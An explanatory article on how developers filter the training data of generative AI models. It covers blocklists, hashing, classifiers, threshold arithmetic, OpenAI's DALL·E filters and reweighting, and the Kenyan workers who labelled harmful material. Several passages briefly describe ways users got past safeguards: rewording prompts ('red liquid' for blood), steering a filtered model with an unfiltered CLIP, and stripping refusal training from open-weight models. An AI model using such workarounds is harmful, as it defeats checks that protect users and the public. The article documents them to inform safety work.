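# Filtering the training data of generative AI models, and the people who review it

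## What training data is and how it can be filtered

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio or video. They learn to do this from patterns in a very large collection of examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by programmers. The training data largely determines what a model can produce. Most of it comes from the web, which includes school essays and holiday photographs but also footage of killings, images of child abuse and instructions for making weapons. Developers therefore remove some of the material before training. A filter is any procedure that does this, from a short list of banned web addresses to a second AI model that scores every picture for violence.

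### How a model learns from examples

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how current models learn. A model consists of layers of small calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. During training, software feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Language models usually learn by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. Many image generators learn by restoring pictures from damaged copies. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode general patterns, such as the shape of a face or the style of a sonnet. They can also encode particular items. GenLaw, a group of researchers who study generative AI and law, reports that models have reproduced passages from copyrighted books,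 access keys for software and people's contact details.

The first and largest stage of training, on a broad collection of data, is called pre-training. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The pre-trained model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer can hardly train it twice, with and without a doubtful batch of data, to find out what the batch does. Many decisions about data are therefore judgement calls with little testing behind them, as GenLaw points out. Experiments on smaller models help, but their results do not always carry over to large ones.

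Some kinds of data contribute far more than others to dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues give two examples. A model that has learned from virology papers may be better able to help with harmful biology, and an image generator that has learned from nude photographs can produce sexual fakes of real people. A model can also combine things it learned separately. Thorn, a non-profit organisation that works against child sexual abuse, warns in a set of principles for AI companies that some models can combine adult sexual content with innocent pictures of children to produce abuse imagery. Deleting every abusive image from the training data would not rule that out. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled evidence that a larger share of unsafe images in the training data causes an image generator to produce unsafe images more often, although some unsafe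 output persisted after heavy filtering.

Some researchers would keep a portion of toxic text in the training data so that the model can recognise it, and would control the model's output rather than remove all such text. A model trained without any toxic text may also be worse at summarising news articles that contain it.

### Where the data comes from

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the summaries from the summer of 2026 give a fair idea of what it usually contains. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler (a program that visits websites and copies them). It also lists material from commercial partners, conversations from users of products such as ChatGPT who have not opted out, work by hired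 professionals, and synthetic data (the output of other AI models). The total exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1 billion images.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes a similar mixture for the language model Claude Opus 5, plus physical texts that the company acquired. Black Forest Labs, which makes image and video generators, ran no crawler for its model FLUX 3, according to its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). It relied instead on open, purchased and licensed collections, data from its users, and images from its own earlier models, and still gathered more than 1 billion images.

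All three companies say much less about what they removed. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. Anthropic covers the subject in one sentence, and Black Forest Labs refers the reader to a separate policy. None of them reports an error rate or how many items it removed. In its documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that safety classifiers "help prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content. That claim is suitably modest, but an outsider can't check it. Research teams that publish their datasets tend to explain far more.

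### The steps of a filtering pipeline

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) give one of the fuller accounts of filtering. They reduced 2.9 billion pairs of images and captions to 103.8 million for training image generators. Like most filtering, theirs started with the choice of sources. A developer who leaves out a whole website doesn't have to judge its individual pages, but the decision relies on an assumption about what the source contains, and large sources contain unexpected material. From LAION, a collection of web images and their largest source, Aubin and colleagues kept only the images that also appeared in a vetted "safe" release, which removed 1.29 million.

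A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses whose presence causes an item to be removed. Checking against one takes little enough computation to run over a copy of the whole web. *CuraWeb* (2026), a collection of English web text, used a list of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, which cut 41.4 billion documents to 39.1 billion. Blocking by address ignores what is on each page, so the same text on an unlisted site gets through. Word lists can also miss unwanted text. People online write "seggs" for "sex" to get past moderation, and a list with only the ordinary spelling will miss it. Filtering by keywords can also remove useful text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a language model for European languages, sorted its Russian training text into 200 topic groups and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. A piece of propaganda and a historian's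 account of the same war share much of their vocabulary, so a rule like this is likely to delete both.

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known illegal files. It suits child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to hold in most countries, because a company can look for a known image without keeping a copy or asking an employee to view it. Black Forest Labs reports in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit, to filter known CSAM from its training data this way. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash, which records the coarse layout of a picture, survives resizing and recompression. Neither kind can recognise an abusive image that hasn't been catalogued. Perceptual hashes can also match unrelated pictures. Aubin and colleagues found nearly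 identical fingerprints for a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, apparently because each picture showed a small object on a plain background.

To filter items that are not on a list, developers need a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as graphic violence. It learns from examples that people called labellers have sorted into harmful and harmless, as with OpenAI's filter for its image generator DALL·E 2. Sometimes software supplies the labels instead. For text quality, a common shortcut is to label Wikipedia and books as good and the general web as bad. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a paper on a language model, used a blocklist to remove malicious sites and then ran a classifier for "sensitive content" over the remaining web pages. This order is typical because a blocklist takes less computation and leaves fewer pages for the classifier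 to score.

Unlike a list, a classifier can judge an image that no person has looked at, but it inherits the errors and gaps in the labels it was trained on. GenLaw gives the example of Facebook's moderation once flagging the text of the American Declaration of Independence as hate speech. Thorn cautions that detectors for adult content can miss the signs specific to CSAM, so a company that runs only those detectors has not properly checked for CSAM. Aubin and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps by running three detectors for nudity and other unsafe content and deleting an image if any of them flagged it. This removed another 1.19 million images, including a number of false positives, which are harmless items that a filter flags as harmful. Near the cut-off of one detector, the pictures were mostly mild or entirely safe, and the nudity in them was typically in paintings and sculptures.

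People do only a few parts of the work. They label examples for the classifier and check samples of what it kept or removed. They rarely inspect the whole collection, and with billions of items they could not. After the automatic steps, Aubin and colleagues looked by hand at the 100 images that most resembled a small set of known unsafe ones, and found nothing further to remove. Those were sensible images to check, but there were 118.6 million in total, and a search by resemblance will not find harmful pictures of a different kind. Their documentation describes the safety scores as "not human-verified at scale". For the image generator *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025), developers collected dozens of examples of illegal or meaningless images, then used software to find and delete similar ones.

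Removing duplicates usually cuts far more data than any of these other filters. In *CuraWeb*, it reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A duplicate filter does not judge content, but it matters for safety because a model is more likely to memorise an item that appears many times in its training data. The filter can also mistake different items for duplicates. The copy detector used for *MONET* treated two bar charts with the same design but entirely different data as the same picture.

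The last tool is a record of where each item came from. Such records do not detect harm, but if a source later turns out to be bad, a developer can use them to find and delete what came from it. However, a web address does not prove authorship or consent. A private chat can end up on a public page because one of the two people posted it or because someone stole it. Many researchers now publish a datasheet describing how they gathered and processed a collection, but even a long datasheet answers only a small part of what a user might want to know.

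Removing much of a dataset is poor evidence that the rest is safe. For the image generator *WeLM-Image* (2026), filtering reduced about 5 billion raw images to 0.6 billion, but the filters also targeted blur, low resolution and duplicates. In *MONET*, the safety steps removed only 2.1% of the 121.1 million images left after the first selection for size and attractiveness.

Each step also removes useful data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the making of a language model, says that "every filtering decision trades corpus quality against token volume." The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which developers of an image generator applied extra rules on brightness, proportions and watermarks, and kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. The resulting model was worse overall, and its score for rendering written text fell from 0.52 to 0.12,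 so the developers dropped the filter. That filter was meant to improve quality, but one aimed at violence or abuse can also remove valuable data that its designers were not thinking about.

### What a threshold does: a worked example

A classifier typically gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags an item. Aubin and colleagues, for instance, tuned the threshold for their watermark detector by hand and settled on 0.34. Two measures describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.

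Suppose a developer has 100 million images, of which 1 million are violent, and filters them with a classifier that has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless images. The filter would remove 950,000 violent images and leave 50,000. It would also remove 3.96 million of the 99 million harmless images. Only about 19% of the 4.91 million removed images would be violent, so the filter would catch most of the violent images, but most of what it removed would be harmless.

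Lowering the threshold catches more violent images but also flags more harmless ones. The middle column of the table shows the example above, and the outer columns show plausible results for the same classifier at other thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Middle threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless images wrongly flagged | 10% | 4% | 1% |
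| Violent images removed | 990,000 | 950,000 | 800,000 |
| Violent images left in | 10,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmless images removed | 9.9 million | 3.96 million | 990,000 |
| Precision | 9% | 19% | 45% |
| Hours to check all flagged images | 30,250 | 13,600 | 4,970 |

The last row assumes that a reviewer, a person who looks at the material and decides what it is, spends ten seconds on each image. At that pace, checking all 100 million images by hand would take about 278,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 150 people. Checking only the images flagged at the middle threshold would take about 13,600 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight people. Companies run a classifier first mainly to reduce this labor.

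Reviewers who see only flagged images can keep harmless ones in the collection, but they never see the 50,000 violent images that the classifier missed. To find those, someone has to sample the images that the filter kept, of which only about 1 in 1,900 is violent. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 of them at random will more often than not find no violent images, so a clean sample of that size doesn't rule out tens of thousands in the collection.

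Precision also depends on how common harmful material is in the data. If only 10,000 of the 100 million images were violent and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 420 flagged images would be violent. For very rare categories, a classifier used alone will flag far more harmless items than harmful ones, unless its threshold is set so high that it misses many of the harmful ones.

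Real filters face difficulties that the arithmetic leaves out, since it assumes everyone agrees on which images are violent. Bengio and colleagues stress that harmfulness depends on context, and that the web's many languages and cultural bias in moderation add to the errors. The 4% wrongly removed is also unlikely to be spread evenly. If it falls mostly on war reporting, or on one group's way of writing, the data will have a large gap there that the average doesn't show.

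### Safeguards that come after training data

Filtering limits what a model learns, while the protections that developers add later restrain a model that has already learned. One of these, refusal training, is fine-tuning that makes the model decline harmful requests. Prompt and output checks are separate programs that screen what users ask for and what the model produces. OpenAI (2025) lists such real-time detection, backed by human reviewers, separately from its filtering of training data. A company may well address different harms at different stages. Black Forest Labs describes a training-data filter for nudity, pornography and known CSAM, while its filters for violence and gore run on the services it hosts. Its later fine-tuning against sexual fakes and CSAM reduced the vulnerabilities that testers found by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. If a company publishes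 an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, users can leave out the prompt and output checks and may be able to undo the refusal training. To undo a filter, they would have to supply the missing data themselves, which is a serious obstacle for some kinds of material but not for others.

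## OpenAI's filter for violent and sexual images in DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 is a model that generates images from text descriptions, which OpenAI opened to a small group of users in April 2022. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. Before training, OpenAI removed many that its software had flagged for graphic violence or sexual content. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the model, mentions this filter in half a sentence. In June 2022 OpenAI published a much fuller account, *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post by the researcher Alex Nichol. Nichol explains how OpenAI built the filter, how the filter distorted the data, and how OpenAI tried to correct the distortion, but leaves out most of the figures an outsider would need to judge the filter's accuracy.

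### The earlier filters for GLIDE

OpenAI had already tried the approach on GLIDE, an image generator from December 2021. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) described a large model, but OpenAI released only a much smaller one, GLIDE (filtered). Anyone could download the released model and run it without OpenAI's supervision, so OpenAI removed all pictures of people from the model's training data, along with pictures of violent objects and some hate symbols.

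To build the people filter, OpenAI's researchers labeled several thousand random images by whether they contained a person. They then used CLIP, another OpenAI model, to convert each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They trained a simple classifier to separate the lists for images with people from the rest, and set its threshold so that it missed fewer than 1% of the images with people. An early version overlooked people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, but using a version of CLIP that captured finer detail fixed all the misses the researchers had noticed.

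Violent images are rarer, so random sampling would have turned up few examples. Nichol and colleagues instead used CLIP to search the collection for words such as "weapon" and "violence", which gave them a few hundred positive and negative examples. They trained a classifier on these, then went through several rounds of labelling more images near its decision boundary, where it was least certain, and retraining it. This procedure, called active learning, means that people spend little time labelling images the classifier already gets right.

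The same search found hardly any hate symbols. The team collected pictures of swastikas and Confederate flags from a search engine and trained a classifier on only those two symbols. They expected the classifier to have a strong American and Western bias and to leave other hate symbols in the data.

OpenAI checked the people filter and the violence filter on 1,024 images each and found no misses. This is stronger evidence that the people filter works, because pictures of people are common and a batch of that size must have contained many. If 1% of images were violent, a random batch would contain about ten, and a filter that misses one violent image in ten would still catch all of them about a third of the time.

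Testers who tried to misuse GLIDE (filtered) could not get it to produce a recognisable human. They then paired it with a publicly available CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, which can steer an image generator by scoring how well each draft matches the request. Together, the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about as well with another public image generator, so OpenAI's release probably added little to what people could already do, but a developer who filters one model cannot control which other models users combine with it.

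GLIDE (filtered) also drew harmless things, such as orange triangles and recycling symbols, less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on OpenAI's full dataset, although no filter had targeted them. Nichol and colleagues suspected that this was because the filtered model had less data to learn from.

### Choosing images for people to label

DALL·E 2 had to be able to draw people, so its filter covered only graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI started by writing a specification of each category. The specifications determine how to label borderline images, such as a photograph of surgery or a painted nude, and a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will be inconsistent too. The post doesn't include the specifications, but Nichol later names the definition of the categories as a possible source of bias.

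The company then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and trained a first classifier. A few hundred examples cannot represent the variety in hundreds of millions of images, so the company used active learning to find more. It chose these images in two ways, one to reduce false positives and the other to reduce false negatives.

To reduce the classifier's false positives, OpenAI set the threshold so low that it flagged nearly 100% of the known harmful images, along with many harmless ones. Labellers then marked each flagged image as harmful or harmless. Most were harmless, and these corrections taught the classifier what it had been wrongly flagging. In the worked example above, the lowest threshold had a precision of 9%, so a labeller would see about ten harmless images for every violent one.

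OpenAI also presents the lower threshold as a way to spare labellers from harmful material. It does show them a lower concentration of violent and sexual images than a higher threshold would, but still a far higher concentration than a random sample would. In the same example, only one image in 100 in the whole collection was violent.

To find the violent images that its classifier failed to flag, OpenAI needed to know what kinds of harmful image the classifier tended to miss. The company set aside some of the labelled images, trained a version of the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the ones set aside, because a classifier usually gets its own training examples right. It did this hundreds of times, setting aside different images each time, a method called cross-validation. The versions repeatedly missed some of the harmful images that they had not trained on.

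Software then searched the unlabelled collection for the pictures that most resembled these images, called their nearest neighbours, and people labelled the results. For example, if the classifier kept missing black-and-white photographs of injuries, the search would find more black-and-white photographs, some of injuries and some not, and the classifier would learn from their labels to tell the two apart. On OpenAI's computers, the training and searching took minutes rather than hours or days.

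The search can only start from a harmful image that somebody has already labelled. If neither the first few hundred examples nor the later additions showed a particular type of violence, the classifier could keep missing it without anyone noticing. OpenAI does not report who labelled the images or how many they labelled in total. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that an outside firm began work on graphic images for OpenAI in early 2022, but did not specify which product the work was for.

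### What the filter removed, and the evidence that it worked

For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. Nichol's reason is that the company can later fine-tune the model on material the filter should have kept, whereas it is "much harder" to make the model forget something it has learned. This is a good argument for a filter aimed at graphic material, but it depends on the developer noticing what is missing.

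The filter removed roughly 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy, so those that did made up less than 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI described the false positives as a drawback and hoped that better filters would let it recover some of the data. It gave no figure for the finished filter's recall, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many violent or sexual images remained.

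To see whether filtering changed what a model produces, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered model generally produced less of that content. This comparison is much better evidence than a count of deleted files, because the data is the only planned difference between the models. OpenAI did not publish an unsafe output rate for either model (the share of outputs that a safety classifier judges harmful for a stated set of prompts), so the reduction could have been small or nearly total. Friedrich and colleagues later measured this kind of effect in a controlled experiment.

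Figures from the early use of DALL·E 2 don't isolate the effect of the filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had created over three million images. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that OpenAI's system had flagged 0.05% of them as possible violations and that human reviewers had confirmed 30% of those, or about 450 images. The users were a selected group, and other software screened their prompts, so the low number reflects the whole system and the people using it.

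### Why the filtered model drew fewer women

For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered GLIDE model produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively. OpenAI had not expected this difference, and nobody had tried to remove businesswomen from the data.

Nichol suggests two causes. Pictures on the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter for sexual content would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have been biased, flagging innocent pictures of women more readily than similar pictures of men. A better classifier would fix only the second problem, and OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed.

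OpenAI measured the filter's overall effect by counting words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" in the captions before and after filtering. Every image had a caption, although the filter analyzed only the images. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Captions are an imperfect guide, because many captions for pictures of women do not include the word "woman", but the count covered the entire dataset and took only a few minutes.

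The change in the captions looks small next to the change in the pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still make up about 48% of the mentions of the two words afterwards. OpenAI does not explain how a shift of that size could remove almost all the women from the pictures generated for one prompt. Filtering may have removed a much larger share of the pictures of women in offices than of pictures of women in general. The model may also have exaggerated the imbalance. Nichol and colleagues had found that a common technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely also amplified biases in GLIDE (filtered).

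Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) described the result as a trade-off between two harms to women. OpenAI had filtered sexual content partly because it harms women disproportionately, but the filtered model then showed women less often. A developer who trains only a filtered model might never find such an effect. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of another image filter, cites research showing that the image generator Stable Diffusion underrepresents marginalised groups. Without a version trained on unfiltered data, it is hard to tell how much of that comes from filtering and how much from the web.

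### Correcting the balance by reweighting

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining image counted in training. The method, called reweighting, multiplies each image's training error by a number called its weight, which is unrelated to the weights inside the model. An image with a weight of 2 influences the model about as much as two copies of it would.

Nichol explains the idea with a dataset in which half the photographs show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, cats make up two thirds of what is left, and a model trained on it would probably draw too many cats. Counting each remaining dog photograph twice restores the balance.

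With real data, nobody can list every group that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. It gives a probability for each answer, and the weight of an image is

weight = P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image).

To see why this works, suppose one kind of image makes up a share *u* of the unfiltered dataset and a share *f* of the filtered one. Because the classifier is given equal numbers of images from both, an image of that kind has probability *u* / (*u* + *f*) of coming from the unfiltered dataset and *f* / (*u* + *f*) of coming from the filtered one. The weight is the first probability divided by the second, which is *u* / *f*. Multiplying *f* by this weight gives *u*, the share before filtering. For example, if the classifier gives an image a probability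 of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, since images like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered dataset as of the filtered one.

The table applies the formula to 100 cats and 100 dogs.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 100 | 100 |
| Images after filtering | 50 | 25 |
| Share before filtering (*u*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering (*f*) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
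| Probability of "unfiltered" | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Probability of "filtered" | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Images after filtering × weight | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The weight for dogs is twice the weight for cats, as in Nichol's simpler version.

The correction fails if this classifier can tell exactly which images the filter kept. Each of the 75 surviving animals appears once in the filtered dataset and once in the unfiltered one, so such a classifier would score surviving dogs and cats alike. Every survivor would get the same weight, and there would still be twice as many cats. The classifier has to detect that dogs in general have become scarcer without learning which dogs the filter removed. OpenAI deliberately used a simple one, built on a small CLIP model, so that it would pick up only broad categories.

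OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had found bias, the model now behaved much more like the unfiltered one. When each caption was given the same weight as its image, the shifts in the frequency of "woman" and "man" both fell to about 1%. Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved back towards their original frequency.

Reweighting cannot recover the content of deleted pictures. If the filter had removed most photographs of women swimming, giving more weight to photographs of women in offices would restore the proportion of women, but the data would still contain few photographs of women swimming. OpenAI also aimed only for a model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already drew more male chief executives than female ones. In July 2022, OpenAI added a measure to the finished system, without changing the training data,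 that took effect when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. Users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

### Removing duplicates

OpenAI made one more change to the dataset because earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced training images exactly. The company generated pictures for 50,000 captions from the training data, compared each with the original, and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the dataset. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly with the hands at different hours.

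To remove duplicates, OpenAI looked for groups of similar images and kept one from each. Comparing every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a trial on part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed the rest because the two images were in different clusters. Repeating the search with five different sets of clusters, each dividing the images differently, raised the figure to 97%.

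Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, about five times the share removed by the filter for violence and sex. Some of the deleted images differed in useful ways, and OpenAI worried that a model trained on fewer pictures of clocks would be worse at telling the time. It trained one model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, and human raters slightly preferred the second model's pictures. When OpenAI repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, it found no copied images, even when it compared each generated picture with the whole training set. Other prompts could still produce a few rare copies. OpenAI published no similar comparison of quality for the filter that removed violent and sexual images.

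### DALL·E 3 and a looser filter

A year later OpenAI partly reversed its decision to remove too much rather than too little. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document published with the next version of the model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for the material that concerned it most, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. An image now needed a higher score before the broad filters removed it. OpenAI writes that it "lowered the threshold", but in the sense used here it raised the threshold.

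OpenAI's stated reasons for the change are that it enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women, whose pictures had made up a disproportionate share of what the sexual-content filter removed. So the company came to treat the false positives as a problem, even though it had a statistical correction for them. OpenAI doesn't report how many images it regained or how far the bias fell.

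A looser filter leaves more suggestive material in the data, and early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce what OpenAI calls "racy" images, sometimes when users hadn't asked for them. A prompt about a person at a picnic in the park could occasionally produce a suggestive picture, and the problem was most noticeable with images of women. The card describes no version trained with the old filter, so it is unclear whether the looser one caused this. Users could also get around banned words by describing the same thing differently, such as by asking for "red liquid" instead of blood.

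OpenAI relied on later checks to deal with this. It screened prompts, had ChatGPT refuse or rewrite some of them, and built a classifier to examine every finished picture for racy content. The labels for this classifier came mostly from software. OpenAI first labelled each picture by whether its prompt looked unsafe, which introduced many errors because an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture. It then used a Microsoft image classifier to correct the labels, and people checked a sample of 1,024 images to set the cut-off.

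The early classifier often missed small offensive areas in otherwise harmless images. To correct this, OpenAI pasted pieces of racy images into harmless ones and trained the classifier on the results. It also pasted harmless pieces into harmless images, so that the classifier would not learn to flag anything that looked pasted. After these and other changes, the classifier caught 50 of 64 especially difficult images, up from one. Its false-positive rate on another test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. With all the protections in place, prompts chosen to provoke unintended racy images produced them 0.7% of the time.

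This division of labour makes sense for a service that OpenAI runs itself. An output classifier that blocks a harmless picture annoys one user, who can try again, while a training-data filter that deletes too many pictures of women affects everything the model generates. The arrangement would make less sense for an open-weight model, since users could run it without the output classifier.

### What OpenAI publishes about its 2026 image models

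OpenAI has continued to filter its image data but now publishes much less about how it does so. In its 2024 documentation for GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that it removed graphic sexual material and child sexual abuse material from its image-generation datasets. It also used digital fingerprints to find and delete pictures whose owners had opted out of training.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) doesn't cover training data, but it gives detailed figures for later checks on prompts and images. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden images. Of the 3,112 images generated in the model's standard mode, 685 (22.0%) violated OpenAI's policy. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of those, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. Together they would have missed 27 forbidden images, so 99.1% of all images would have been either acceptable or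 blocked.

In a slower mode that reasons before drawing, only 6.7% of images violated the policy. OpenAI credits this to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The checks missed a larger share of the forbidden images in this mode, 12.5%, but the model produced so few of them that the final violation rate was almost the same.

The 22.0% figure means that the standard model could still draw many forbidden things, whatever filtering its training data had gone through. It doesn't measure how well that filtering worked, because OpenAI's policy also covers images such as deceptive pictures of real people, which a model can produce after learning only from ordinary photographs.

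OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) includes a paragraph on training data. In it, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" and, as it does for GPT-5.6, safety classifiers. These are meant to reduce material such as sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI used nearly the same paragraph for its video generator Sora 2. The company doesn't disclose what share of the data it removed, where it set its thresholds, or whether it corrected for pictures of women lost to filtering.

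The main version of the model showed the user a forbidden image in response to 1.09% of the hostile prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous model, a difference that was not statistically significant. For sexual prompts the new model's figure was 0.52%, but only 10.4% of those prompts led to a safe picture, and the later checks blocked the other 89.1%. In 2026 OpenAI thus published unsafe output rates but not how much data it had removed, whereas in 2022 it had published the amount removed but no unsafe output rate.

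OpenAI's *Deployment safety* website has since listed a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. The website's summary of the card mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but not training data.

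## Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual material for OpenAI

OpenAI has not said who labelled the images for DALL·E 2's filter, but much has been reported about people who labelled text for the company in Nairobi, Kenya, from November 2021 to March 2022. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for clients such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. Most of the details come from Perrigo's investigation, published in TIME magazine in January 2023. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who asked to remain anonymous.

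### The text contracts

OpenAI needed the labels to build a classifier that could recognise violent, sexist and racist text, as Facebook had already done for hate speech. GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the web and was prone to producing such text. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to read through its training data.

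In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. It sent the firm tens of thousands of text passages, many of which seemed to come from the worst parts of the web. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers, split into three teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled the passages to train the classifier.

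OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that it built the classifier into ChatGPT to catch toxic output before users saw it, and that the labels also helped it remove toxic text from training data. Perrigo gives no figures for the classifier's accuracy or for how much text OpenAI removed.

Some passages did not fit the categories. In March 2022 a labeller read an explicit story in which a character is raped and later seems to take part willingly, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence. The document with her question contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

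### Pay, workload and counselling

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Agents, the junior labellers who made up most of the teams, received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. They also got a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for an agent who exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

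Sama said that the $12.50 fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders' salaries, so the gap between $12.50 and $1.32 isn't all profit. The labels were still cheap for OpenAI. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work, and OpenAI paid only about $150,000 because the contracts ended early.

The workers and Sama gave Perrigo different accounts of the job.

| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
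|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; for two workers, group sessions only | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The workers' pay figures are better supported, since Perrigo saw payslips and Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range. The workload is less certain, because the higher figures come from three people's recollections. Labellers would have had just over two minutes per passage with a quota of 250, and almost eight with a quota of 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. A labeller with the higher quota would have had to skim the longest passages or rush the rest.

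The two accounts of counselling could both be partly true, since therapists may have been on call while workers felt too much pressure to leave their desks. But one worker said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions, and Sama did not explain this in its statement. According to BigDATAwire, Sama also told the news site Quartz that it offered meditation, prayer, nursing, gaming and meals. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

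### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, in which Sama's staff had to find and deliver violent and sexual images. OpenAI had supplied the material for the text project. It did not tell Perrigo what the images were for, beyond saying that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer.

Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images. According to a billing document, some belonged to category C4, OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse. Others belonged to C3, which included bestiality, rape and sexual slavery, or to V3, which covered graphic depictions of death, violence or serious injury. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the batch, or about 56 cents an image. That equals 63 hours at the text project's hourly rate, but Perrigo does not report how the companies set the fee.

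US law makes it a crime to possess or send images of child sexual abuse, so both companies had a serious problem if the C4 label was accurate. Both described the incident as a miscommunication, but they disagreed about where it occurred.

Sama said that its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content. It said OpenAI sent "additional instructions" that referred to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's team in East Africa raised concerns with executives, and the firm stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed staff who had dealt with OpenAI and had not put the request through the proper checks.

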